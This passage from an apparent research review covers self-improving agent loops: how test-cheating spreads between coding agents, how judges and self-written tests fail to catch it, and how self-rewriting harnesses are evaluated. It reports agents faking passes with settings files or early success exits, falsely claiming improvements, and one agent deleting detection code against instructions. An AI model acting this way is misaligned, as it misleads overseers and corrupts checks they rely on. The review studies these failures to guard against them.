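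The planted cheat cannot explain all of this. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid did not control, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Most of the cheats in that round must have come from agents who had not seen the planted one. In a separate test of one explanation, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record. Honest failures can apparently make agents look for another way to pass. The gap between 44% and 2% also has the same weakness as the gap in the live teams, because after the planting, which agents had a cheating neighbour was no longer random.

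On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these were probably not the agents from the first problem behaving better later. The counts are consistent with eight networks on the first problem and four on the second. If so, a planted cheater set off no cheating in any of the four networks on the second problem, and the spread of cheating depends strongly on the problem.

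Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show what can happen after an agent sees a cheat, but give little evidence of how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

### Which models copy

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite ranking of models. They trained two small open models to cheat on programming tasks, then showed those models' work to 14 other models. One of the trained models usually cheated by adding a settings file that made the testing program report failures as passes, and the other usually did so by ending the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

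The table gives results for the settings-file cheat. In the first column, a model saw ten of the cheating agent's earlier solutions to other tasks and had one attempt at a new task. The second column covers only tasks where the first attempt failed. The model then saw the test output and could try again for up to eight rounds. In the last column, the two agents worked side by side for 12 rounds and stored their code and results in a shared memory.

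| Model | One attempt | Retries after failing | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 37% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% | 0% |

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model did not. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied most, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all on its first attempt. The two studies shared no commercial models, and Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between versions. The tasks also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a test that no honest program could pass, whereas the instructions in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had no such rule and honest success was possible.

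Vaid's agents could also run the visible tests before submitting, so their situation is closer to the column with retries, where GPT-5.5 cheated on a quarter of the tasks. A model that appears not to cheat in a single attempt may cheat after several failures, and agents in a loop fail often. Opus 4.7's low figure with retries is hard to compare with its single-attempt figure, because many of its cheats had already passed on the first attempt. Neither study supports a general claim that one company's models resist copying better than another's.

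Cheating also spread from planners to workers. When a model trained to cheat wrote only the plan, and a model without that training wrote the code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 10% of tasks in a single attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13%. Neither cheated when the planner was honest. Sonnet was therefore more likely to follow a plan that involved cheating than to copy a cheat from code.

### When honest solutions run out

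Hu and colleagues also built chains in which only the first agent learned directly from the trained cheater. Each later agent saw solutions that had passed the tests in the previous step. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. But on tasks that a model usually failed to solve honestly, cheating persisted in several chains, and it increased in one type of chain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

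Their mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions are cheats, and each agent reads k of them. It then sees a cheat with a probability of about kx. If seeing one cheat leads it to cheat with probability θ, about kxθ of all attempts are cheats. Let u be the share of attempts that succeed honestly. Only passing work goes on to the next agent, so the new share of cheats is roughly kxθ/u. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

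R = kθ/u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, and cheating fades. If they solve only 25% honestly, R is 2 and cheating doubles at each step while it is still rare, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

For a loop, this means cheating is most likely to spread near a plateau, when honest improvements are scarce. The simple gate model likewise predicted trouble once good proposals become rare, but here the agents also learn from the proposals that were accepted.

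The cheats changed as they passed from agent to agent. Later agents in the Gemini chains hid the early exit in otherwise normal code and added comments justifying it, which another model rated as increasingly persuasive. Qwen3-235B cheated on 12% of tasks when shown five solutions from the original cheater, and on 67% when shown five from the sixth agent in the chain.

### What a fresh start removes

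If agents copy what they see, hiding it should reduce cheating. Vaid tested this with a second problem and an empty record. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on the new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, this smaller gap could be due to chance, but a real effect of 15 points would also fit the data.

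Telling an agent to start afresh is much less effective than deleting its history. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied models that had given in to a user's false claim, using 14 combinations of model and question set. Telling the model to reset restored its normal answers in only 2 combinations, and explicitly withdrawing the claim also worked in only 2. Deleting the history worked in all 14, and replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11.

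Summaries are less dependable in long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked persona drift, or changes in a model's usual character, over the first five times the harness summarised one such session. For four Anthropic models, drift increased about as often as it decreased.

Fresh starts also remove good habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through sequences of shopping, travel and search tasks. When the new model was given the full history, it tended to work the way the old one had. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, checked its work less often after taking over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows the average share of the remaining tasks that the new model completed.

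| Switch | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Large model to small | 28.6% | 14.7% |

A summary protected the large model from the small one's habits but roughly halved the small model's success, perhaps because it left out useful facts as well as good examples. Choi and colleagues got better results by summarising only the weaker model's work and keeping the stronger model's history in full. This also beat passing on everything in all 16 of their tests with repeated switches. The method requires knowing which model is stronger. In a loop where every agent runs on the same model, someone would have to judge which parts of the history to copy.

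These results bear on whether delegation reduces or causes drift. A fresh context window removes the examples an agent would otherwise imitate, which helps if the earlier work had gone wrong. It doesn't restore a rule that the brief left out or repair a portfolio or codebase that earlier agents damaged. In Arike and colleagues' successful fresh start, the agent still had its complete original instructions. Cursor, which periodically gives its long-running coding agents fresh starts, also has to decide what each new agent will read.

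### What a shared record brings back

Clearing an agent's context does little if the agent then opens a file that contains the old problem. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, showed this with ideas that they had deliberately evolved to spread, such as a devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over people. In one set-up, two agents briefly exchanged messages, and then the harness wiped their context, so an idea could survive only if an agent had written it into its memory or instruction files. Some ideas still passed through ten agents in a row.

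Many of the ideas changed as agents passed them on. A message that began by declaring AI's "cognitive supremacy" had become, several agents later, an offer to write some monitoring scripts while waiting for instructions from people. The content moved towards what the agents would ordinarily say, much as the theory of repeated rewriting predicts. Ideas changed less when they included orders to copy the text word for word.

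Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not take up AI supremacy. A short warning about such ideas in the agents' standing instructions protected them almost completely. This worked much better than Vaid's warnings, which came after a cheat had been accepted. The difference may be that the agents read the warning before they met the idea, and nothing in their records contradicted it.

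Agents can carry bad habits from one task to the next through ordinary working files, even when no one has planted anything in them. In *No Reset* (2026), agents worked through a series of tasks, keeping their context and files throughout. Unprompted, they wrote small scripts to filter tool output and reused them on later tasks. This saved effort, but it also kept any shortcuts in the scripts in use. On software tasks, the agents opened 24% to 32% fewer files than when they started each task afresh. Giving them a larger context window, with room for more of their history, lowered the accuracy of every leading model tested.

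## Experiments on judging progress

Unlike the researchers in the delegation experiments, an agent working on a new problem has no answer key. The easiest checks to use are the agent's own opinion and another model's opinion, and neither has been very reliable.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reviews experiments on judging progress. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, have a model criticise its own work and try again, which helps only if the model can tell good work from bad. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models correcting themselves without outside feedback did no better on reasoning problems and sometimes did worse. Anthropic reports that Claude favours its own work, and other models do the same when they act as judges. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that this bias was stronger in models that were better at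 recognising their own text. In another experiment that year, a model repeatedly revised essays for a second model to grade, and the grades rose while the quality stagnated or fell.

### Three gates for one sign-up page

Most of this earlier work involved single answers or a few attempts, but Park and Choi tested an agent in a loop. The agent had to increase sign-ups on a website, and it could edit the page, its text and the steps of the sign-up process. A simulator counted how many of a fixed group of visitors signed up, and this count served as the true score. It depended on page size, text length, the number of sign-up steps and whether the page had a clear sign-up button. The agent did not know this formula and had no network connection to the simulator.

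The researchers ran the same agent with three gates. The first accepted any change that the agent made and explained. The second was a judge, a stronger model that read the complete files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts. The researchers told it to reject changes without good evidence and warned it that decorative additions could make the page too heavy. The third accepted a change only if the visitor count rose. After a rejection, the page went back to the last accepted version. Each gate had three runs of six rounds, starting from an average of 33 sign-ups.

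| Gate | Changes accepted per run | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own word | 6.0 | 95 | 77 |
| Judge | 3.0 | 100 | 87 |
| Visitor count | 2.7 | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them its change did not raise the count. The gates all received the same share of these bad proposals but differed in what they let through.

In one run where the gate relied on the agent's report of whether a change helped, the agent first removed two unnecessary steps, then wrote a clearer headline and button, then removed a verification step. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. Over the next three rounds, it added a line about other customers, an email field on the first page and a testimonial. Marketing guides recommend all three, but each one lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

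### Putting the judge into the gate formula

The judge accepted four of the ten harmful changes (40%) and rejected three of the eight good ones (37.5%). For example, it accepted a restyled top section that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups over possible broken links. It could calculate the page's size from the files, but they didn't show how strongly size affected sign-ups.

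In the gate formula, the share of good proposals is q = 8/18, or 0.44, and the judge accepts good changes at a rate of s = 0.625 and harmful ones at f = 0.4. If every good change gains 5 points and every harmful one loses 5, the average round gains 0.44 × 0.625 × 5 = 1.4 points and loses 0.56 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.1, so the true score rises by about 0.3 points per round. A gate that relies on the agent's own claims accepts every change (s = f = 1), and the score falls by about 0.6 points per round. The real runs all ended well above their starting point because the early gains were much larger than the later losses; the new headline and button alone added 48 sign-ups.

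When gains and losses are the same size, the true score rises only if q is above f/(s + f), which is 39% for this judge. If only one proposal in ten were good, the judge's loop would lose about 1.5 points per round. In the run described above, the first three changes were good and the last three were harmful. Six rounds are too few to show a long decline, but the fall from 100 sign-ups to 87 suggests one may have begun.

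These rates come from only 18 decisions. A gate that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would pick at least five of the eight good ones about a third of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that the judge was better than chance. One of the judge's supposed errors may also have been right. The judge rejected the removal of a verification step because this would bring in unverified sign-ups. The removal was a gain of seven in the simulator, but the owner of a real website might well have agreed with the judge.

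### When the files show success

Park and Choi then gave the agent a page with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge now made no errors. Accepting changes on the agent's word still failed, because half the accepted changes met no additional requirement.

They conclude that the judge lacked information, not ability. That is plausible, but judging work against a list of five requirements is also much easier than predicting what visitors will do. A better test would have kept the original task and given the judge the simulator's formula or the visitor counts from earlier rounds. Other research they cite is mixed. Gabor and colleagues (2025) found that model judges were very good at detecting reward hacking in code when the evidence was clear. Advani (2026) tried five judges with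 five different prompts on tasks where a program could check the outcome, and no combination reliably detected agents' false claims of success. Visible evidence therefore seems to help a judge without guaranteeing a correct judgment.

The visitor count might have helped by teaching the agent what visitors respond to. To test this, the researchers removed the numbers from the feedback and told the agent only whether the gate had accepted its change. Final sign-ups averaged 110, compared with 113 with the numbers. Most of the benefit apparently came from blocking harmful changes, although with three runs each, a moderate effect of seeing the numbers could have gone undetected.

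The visitor-count gate could not accept a harmful change by definition, so its perfect record is not a finding. The other results come from one agent model and one simulated market, whose rules the researchers chose. If testimonials had raised sign-ups in the simulator, some of the judge's errors would have been correct decisions. Park and Choi reply that real web experiments look similar, since by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to improve the result. They also changed their main measure to include harmful changes. Their draft plan counted as errors only accepted changes that left the visitor count exactly the same, and by that definition no gate made any errors. The new measure makes sense, because accepting harmful changes is worse than accepting neutral ones, but readers should treat the study as exploratory, as Park and Choi do.

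### Six weeks without new users

The idea for the experiment came from a consumer web service that ran an agent loop for six weeks and 61 rounds. The loop judged its own work and accepted any round that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated. Meanwhile, visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agents noticed the stagnation, but the loop continued because a description of the stagnation could pass as new analysis. After the operators switched to an external check of real outcomes, the agents began to release changes instead of writing analyses.

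Park and Choi present this only as motivation. It is one anonymous case with no comparison, and they do not report that sign-ups rose after the switch. A new service can also fail to attract users for many reasons unrelated to its gate. The gate's requirement for analysis was also met, so the fault lay mainly in what the operators had chosen to measure.

### Agents that write their own tests

Running a test usually gives better evidence than asking for an opinion, but in many loops the agent also writes the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, an agent could rewrite both its program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers also ran each program in hidden games with slightly different conditions, some of which could repeat the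 player's previous move.

The experiment covered seven models and five games. In all 35 combinations, the final program scored at least 70% on the agent's own tests, but 15 of the programs did worse than random play in the hidden games. Six of those were Pong programs with the lowest possible score, −21, which is only slightly below the −20.7 of random play. These agents had never learned the game, but their tests didn't show it. GPT-5.5's Seaquest program passed all its tests but scored zero.

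Other agents improved and then lost their gains. In one series of Breakout games, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. It passed nearly all of its tests throughout. Stricter rules for the tests did not solve the problem. One rule allowed the agent only to strengthen its tests, and another required its program to beat a trivial player. Under each rule, four of six models ended with lower Breakout scores than with no rule.

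The researchers' remedy, SEAL, plays the new program and the current one in games the agent cannot see, and restores the current program and its tests if the new one is clearly worse. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted its change. With SEAL, all six models had higher average Breakout scores than without protection. Gemini 3 Flash's average, for example, rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. In three other games, SEAL improved 9 of 12 results and left 2 unchanged.

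However, a second comparison suggests that the hidden evidence was only part of the reason. When four models made the same number of proposals under each condition, the average Breakout score was 7.7 with no gate and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that relied on the agent's own tests, but restored the old version after a rejection, reached 13.9. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to return to the old version. The results also varied a lot. With the self-test gate, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 in the first comparison and 19.9 in the second.

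SEAL kept earlier gains but did not produce new ones. In a longer run, it accepted two early changes and then rejected 19 in a row, which kept performance level when it might otherwise have declined. Accepting the second change was a mistake, because it lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. The score on the hidden check had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, but that check used a small sample of games, which can give the wrong result.

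Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that sees only what the agent sees. In the terms of the gate formula, it is

s − f ≤ D

where D measures how differently the evidence turns out after good and harmful changes. It is the largest difference in probability, between the two cases, for any event the gate could observe. If an agent claims success after every change, as Park and Choi's did, the claim is equally likely in both cases. A gate that sees nothing else has D = 0, so it cannot accept good changes more often than harmful ones. A smarter gate can use the available evidence better, but it cannot raise D. Running a new test or asking real users can.

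### How far self-grades exaggerate

Agents' own grades can be somewhat informative, especially when the agent is capable. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models build AI agents and try to improve them over several rounds, keeping a new version only if it does better on tests the model wrote. The paper compares these grades with scores on a hidden benchmark over 24 steps by Claude Opus 4.8. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. On six other steps, the self-grade rose while the hidden score stayed flat. The average gain per agent was 16.9 points by Opus's own grades, about five times the 3.2-point gain on the hidden benchmark.

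A modest external check can catch such errors. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) edits the weights of its own model overnight and tries each edit on small tests. One night the edited model completed more tasks in those tests, but a run on 256 tasks that the researchers had held back did not confirm the gain.

Several layers of checks can still miss the same flaw. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a robotics loop that accepted a change only after replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object counted any position inside a sphere around the object as success, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

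### Better checking without an outside score

Two other studies report that agents can improve without any outside score. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) have one agent do a task and another evaluate the result, and they let the system rewrite both agents' harnesses. The evaluator opens files and queries applications instead of relying on the first agent's account. In one case, an earlier version of the evaluator checked only the labels and headings of a budget spreadsheet, while a revised version also read the expense and revenue figures. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if a reviewing model finds its reports on the same work better supported.

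The table compares four methods. For "best of six", the original evaluator chose among six independent attempts. The last column shows a different method that could use the benchmark's scores as it worked.

| Tasks | One attempt | Best of six | Verify by Doing | With benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 22.3% | 31.2% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Bank customer service (τ³ Banking) | 35.1% | 40.5% | 49.5% | 56.4% |
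| Professional documents (GDPval) | 70.8% | 76.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |

Best of six is the fairest comparison because Verify by Doing also makes six attempts, although it uses more computation for checking and editing. Verify by Doing outscores best of six by 5.6 to 9 points. Lin and colleagues measured this gain with the benchmarks' own checks, which the agents never saw. For office workflows and banking, these checks included inspecting the records the agent had left behind, which provide strong evidence. For documents, a language model graded the work using official criteria and experts' versions.

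Much of the gain may come from choosing better among finished attempts. The researchers gave the original and revised evaluators the same six outputs for each office task. The original evaluator picked a successful output on 31.2% of tasks, and the revised evaluator did so on 35.8%.

The gate for changes to the working agent's harness was also fairly good. It accepted 45 of 419 harmful changes, so f was about 11%. It also accepted 156 improvements, but s is unknown because the published counts leave out the improvements it rejected. Accepted improvements outnumbered accepted harmful changes by about 3.5 to 1, compared with 5 to 4 for Park and Choi's judge.

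This does not contradict Park and Choi, because the evaluator could check the records to see whether an agent had sent an email it was supposed to send, while the judge of the sign-up page had no such evidence. The evaluator could still misread what it found. In one task, it mistook the time a file was saved for the date of an invoice report, then replaced a correct report from an earlier round with a wrong one.

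The runs were also very short. Each task had three rounds, and the first adopted no changes. Success on office workflows rose from 30.0% to 34.3% and then 37.0%. The system reset both harnesses before the next task, so nothing could build up across tasks. Lin and colleagues say they have not tested longer runs.

### One revision per answer

Stories and open-ended questions leave no records to inspect. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model score answers against a list of criteria, and they test this verifier before using it. They damage a copy of an answer in one specific way, such as deleting required content or adding an unsupported claim, and check whether the verifier scores the original higher. The test has a known correct result, even though the task itself does not, because the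 copy was deliberately made worse. They then compare verifiers on the type of damage each one detects least reliably, and choose the one that does best.

For each task, the agent writes a draft, the verifier names one weakness, and the agent revises the draft once. The verifier then chooses between the draft and the revision. If it chooses the revision, the agent may store a general lesson for later tasks. The verifier can also be replaced, but only by a new version that does better than the current one on the damaged answers.

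Across six benchmarks, a judge model compared the agent's final answers with answers the same agent had written without feedback. It picked the final answers 59.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 57.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. The agents, the verifier and the judge were all Qwen models, so shared biases may have inflated the result. The gains were smaller where a program could check the answers. On three such benchmarks, the average rose from 36.1% to 38.5%, and in a separate test with OpenAI models, the agent completed 17 of 75 spreadsheets correctly, up from 13.

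The verifier's design mattered. When an ordinary model judge guided the single revision, the final answers won only 48.0% and 46.9% of comparisons, slightly worse than with no feedback. More careful judging can therefore help even without new outside evidence.

The stored lessons contributed little. On one benchmark, the full method scored 58.3%, compared with 56.7% without stored lessons and 50.8% with stored lessons but no revision of the current answer. Almost all the gain came from revising the current answer, which does not make the next answer easier to improve. A stored lesson can also be wrong. In one case, the verifier objected to a correct derivation, the agent cut it down to the final answer, and the verifier accepted the result.

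Xu and colleagues also used a grading model that had played no part in the runs to compare drafts with proposed revisions on a writing benchmark. Its grades make it possible to estimate s and f. The last column of the table shows the threshold that the share of good proposals must exceed for the true score to rise, assuming gains and losses are the same size.

| Gate | Good changes accepted (s) | Harmful changes accepted (f) | Share of good proposals needed |
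|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own word (Park and Choi) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Judge (Park and Choi) | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Tested verifier with Qwen3-8B (Xu and colleagues) | 43% | 21% | 33% |
| Tested verifier with Qwen3.8-27B (Xu and colleagues) | 27% | 12% | 30% |

The tested verifiers let through fewer harmful changes, but they also rejected most of the good ones. The order of the rows is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and the estimates for the verifiers depend on another model's grades. Even the best of these gates needs almost a third of proposals to be good. In Xu and colleagues' data, nearly 60% of the revisions that changed the grade were improvements, well above that threshold. But each answer was revised only once, so the data can't show whether good revisions would run out.

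## Benchmark runs of agents that rewrite themselves

A harness is a program, so a coding agent can edit its own. If the agent gives itself a better tool for changing files, it may solve more programming tasks and make better changes to its harness in the next round, so its gains could compound. Several research groups have built such agents since 2025. They leave the model unchanged and judge new versions of the harness mainly by their benchmark scores.

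### Fifteen rounds on fifty bug reports

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open and overwrite files, run commands and call a few sub-agents. In each round, their system SICA tests the newest version and archives it with its results. The best version so far then looks through the archive, chooses one improvement and writes it into the code. This can take an hour, so a separate model checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task.

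Which version counts as best depends on cost and speed as well as success. For each task, an agent earns

0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

and loses half of this if it runs out of time. Solving a task in 270 seconds for $8 earns 0.575, while failing it in 30 seconds for $1 earns 0.45. Giving up early on a hard task therefore costs the agent surprisingly little.

The main test was a set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The success rate rose from 17% at the start to 53% in round 14 and was 51% in round 15, but it was 47% in round 9 and only 27% in round 13. The run cost about $7,000 in total. Chance alone gives a score on 50 tasks a standard error of about seven points, so the agent clearly improved over the whole run, but it is unclear whether it was still improving after round 9. The peak score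 is also somewhat inflated, because the same 50 tasks were used to help pick the best version.

Many of the gains came from fixing a crude first version. It could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and the agent soon wrote tools to edit selected lines. A separate run on mathematics and science questions, where better file editing doesn't help, brought little improvement. The model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets, while the first version of the agent, which could delegate to o3-mini, averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps added later interrupted the model's own reasoning.

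The researchers hoped that improvements would compound, but they did not run a comparison in which the original agent made every edit. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the later versions were better at editing than the original.

### Keeping every working version

A change that lowers the score today may make a larger improvement possible later, and a loop that always builds on its best version will miss it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept every version that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents.

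Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. OpenAI's model o1 reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. On SWE-bench, the resulting child first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and a child that solves over 40% and ranks among the top two goes on to a total of 200. These scores don't decide whether the child enters the archive. They affect how often it becomes a parent, through the weight

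1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's success rate and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file, to try again if an attempt changed only the test files, and to compare several solutions before choosing one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents.

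The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the system switched off.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the loop continued from its latest working version, even if that version scored badly, and made almost no progress. Continuing from the best agent each time recovered more than half of the loss on both benchmarks. Letting the loop sometimes continue from weaker agents as well added another ten points on SWE-bench. In the Atari experiments, too, much of the benefit of a gate came from being able to return to an earlier version.

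The comparison with the original agent as editor gives the most direct evidence on whether improvements compound, since everything else stayed the same. Letting edited agents make the edits added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Of the new agents they produced, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did the editing. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26.

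Some of the higher score may come from this larger number of candidates. The two runs had the same number of rounds, but the full system cost more than twice as much as the comparison run, which cost about $10,000. More rounds with the original editor might have closed part of the gap, although its gains were already tapering off. The researchers ran the full system three times on Polyglot to check how much the results varied, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

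### Removing the evidence

A separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of reward hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text without running anything, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. Their harness inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so they could detect imitated tool use when the model copied those markers into its own text. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding invented tool use and one for using real tools in every call.

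One agent scored 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as removing invented results from the output. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer detect them. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have selected this one.

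The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents and found that such hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. The agents could still remove the markers, so the gate wasn't an external check.

In the main SWE-bench run, the o1 model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's private tests, so it could in principle have passed on the answers. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no solutions written for specific tests.

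### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent may score well but leave little for later versions to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore chooses parents by the pooled results of an agent and all its descendants. If one agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and its descendants solve 90 of 300, their combined rate is 32.5%. If another solves 30 of 100 and its descendants solve 150 of 300, their combined rate is 45%. The system favours the second agent, although its own score is lower. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the few descendants that exist so far.

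Later systems have surpassed the early scores. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 78.3% on the same set and 93.3% on Polyglot using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These systems used different models, so the rise from an early score of 50% to 78.3% does not measure progress in self-improvement alone.

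*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) compared several search methods using the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent scored 20.0%, SICA 25.1%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%, and the paper's own system, SIFT, 31.1%. The difference between SIFT and the Huxley-Gödel Machine is well within the margin of error for 225 tasks.

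SIFT's main advantage is cost. An edit costs about 12 cents, but testing the edited agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $6. SIFT has a judge model compare the full source code of each new agent with up to ten strong earlier ones, at about 4 cents per comparison. It uses the verdicts to decide which agents to develop and which to test first. The Qwen run cost $34.

The judge also picked an agent that did better on the full benchmark than the agents with the highest search scores. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search. The agent with the best search score solved 19, but over three runs on all 89 tasks it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. A search without a judge also found an agent that solved 19, and it averaged 29.2% on the full set. The agent the judge picked had solved 18 in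 the search and averaged 36.7% on the full set.

Luck can explain the false gains. Suppose 30 agents are all as good as the starting agent, with a 28% chance of solving each task. On average, the luckiest would solve about 20 of 50 tasks. Luck matters less if some tasks are always easy and others always hard, but picking the highest of many noisy scores still favours lucky agents. The judge avoided one such agent by reading its code. The agent's main addition, a tool for checking its own work, was switched off by default. Park and Choi's judge, by contrast, could not predict visitors' responses from a web page's files. The TerminalBench result comes from one search with the first judge, though another search with a weaker judge also found an agent that held up, at 34.5%.

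### Evaluators that change with the agents

A fixed benchmark eventually stops distinguishing good agents from better ones, and some tasks have none. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the loop improve its evaluators too. In its coding runs, each version contains a coder and a code reviewer, and the coder's score depends on both the benchmark's tests and the reviewer's verdicts.

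If agents could freely rewrite their own reviewer, they might make it more lenient. The system therefore divides the search into epochs and keeps one reviewer unchanged throughout each. During an epoch, it tests possible replacements on a fixed set of patches (proposed code changes) that already have an accept or reject verdict. A replacement takes over at the end of the epoch only if it did better than the current reviewer on these patches. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

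The fixed set limits how far the gate can drift. If every reviewer's measured accuracy is within 3 points of its true accuracy, a new reviewer can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. This happens when the test overstates the new reviewer's accuracy by 3 points and understates the old one's by 3.

The researchers compared this system with a search that used a fixed evaluator. Both started from GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, meaning the model thought only briefly before acting. The table shows success on held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks.

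| Harness | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Found with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Found with changing evaluators | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

At first, the two searches found similarly good coders for the same number of tokens. The search with a fixed evaluator then found nothing better, while the other continued to improve. The harness found by that second search beat the standard harness by 13.3 points at low effort but only 2.7 at high effort, so letting the model think longer could provide much of the same benefit. Its lead over the harness from the fixed-evaluator search may also be small. All the percentages for the two evolved harnesses are multiples of 1/28, and if the held-out set has 28 tasks, 82.1% and 75.0% differ by two tasks.

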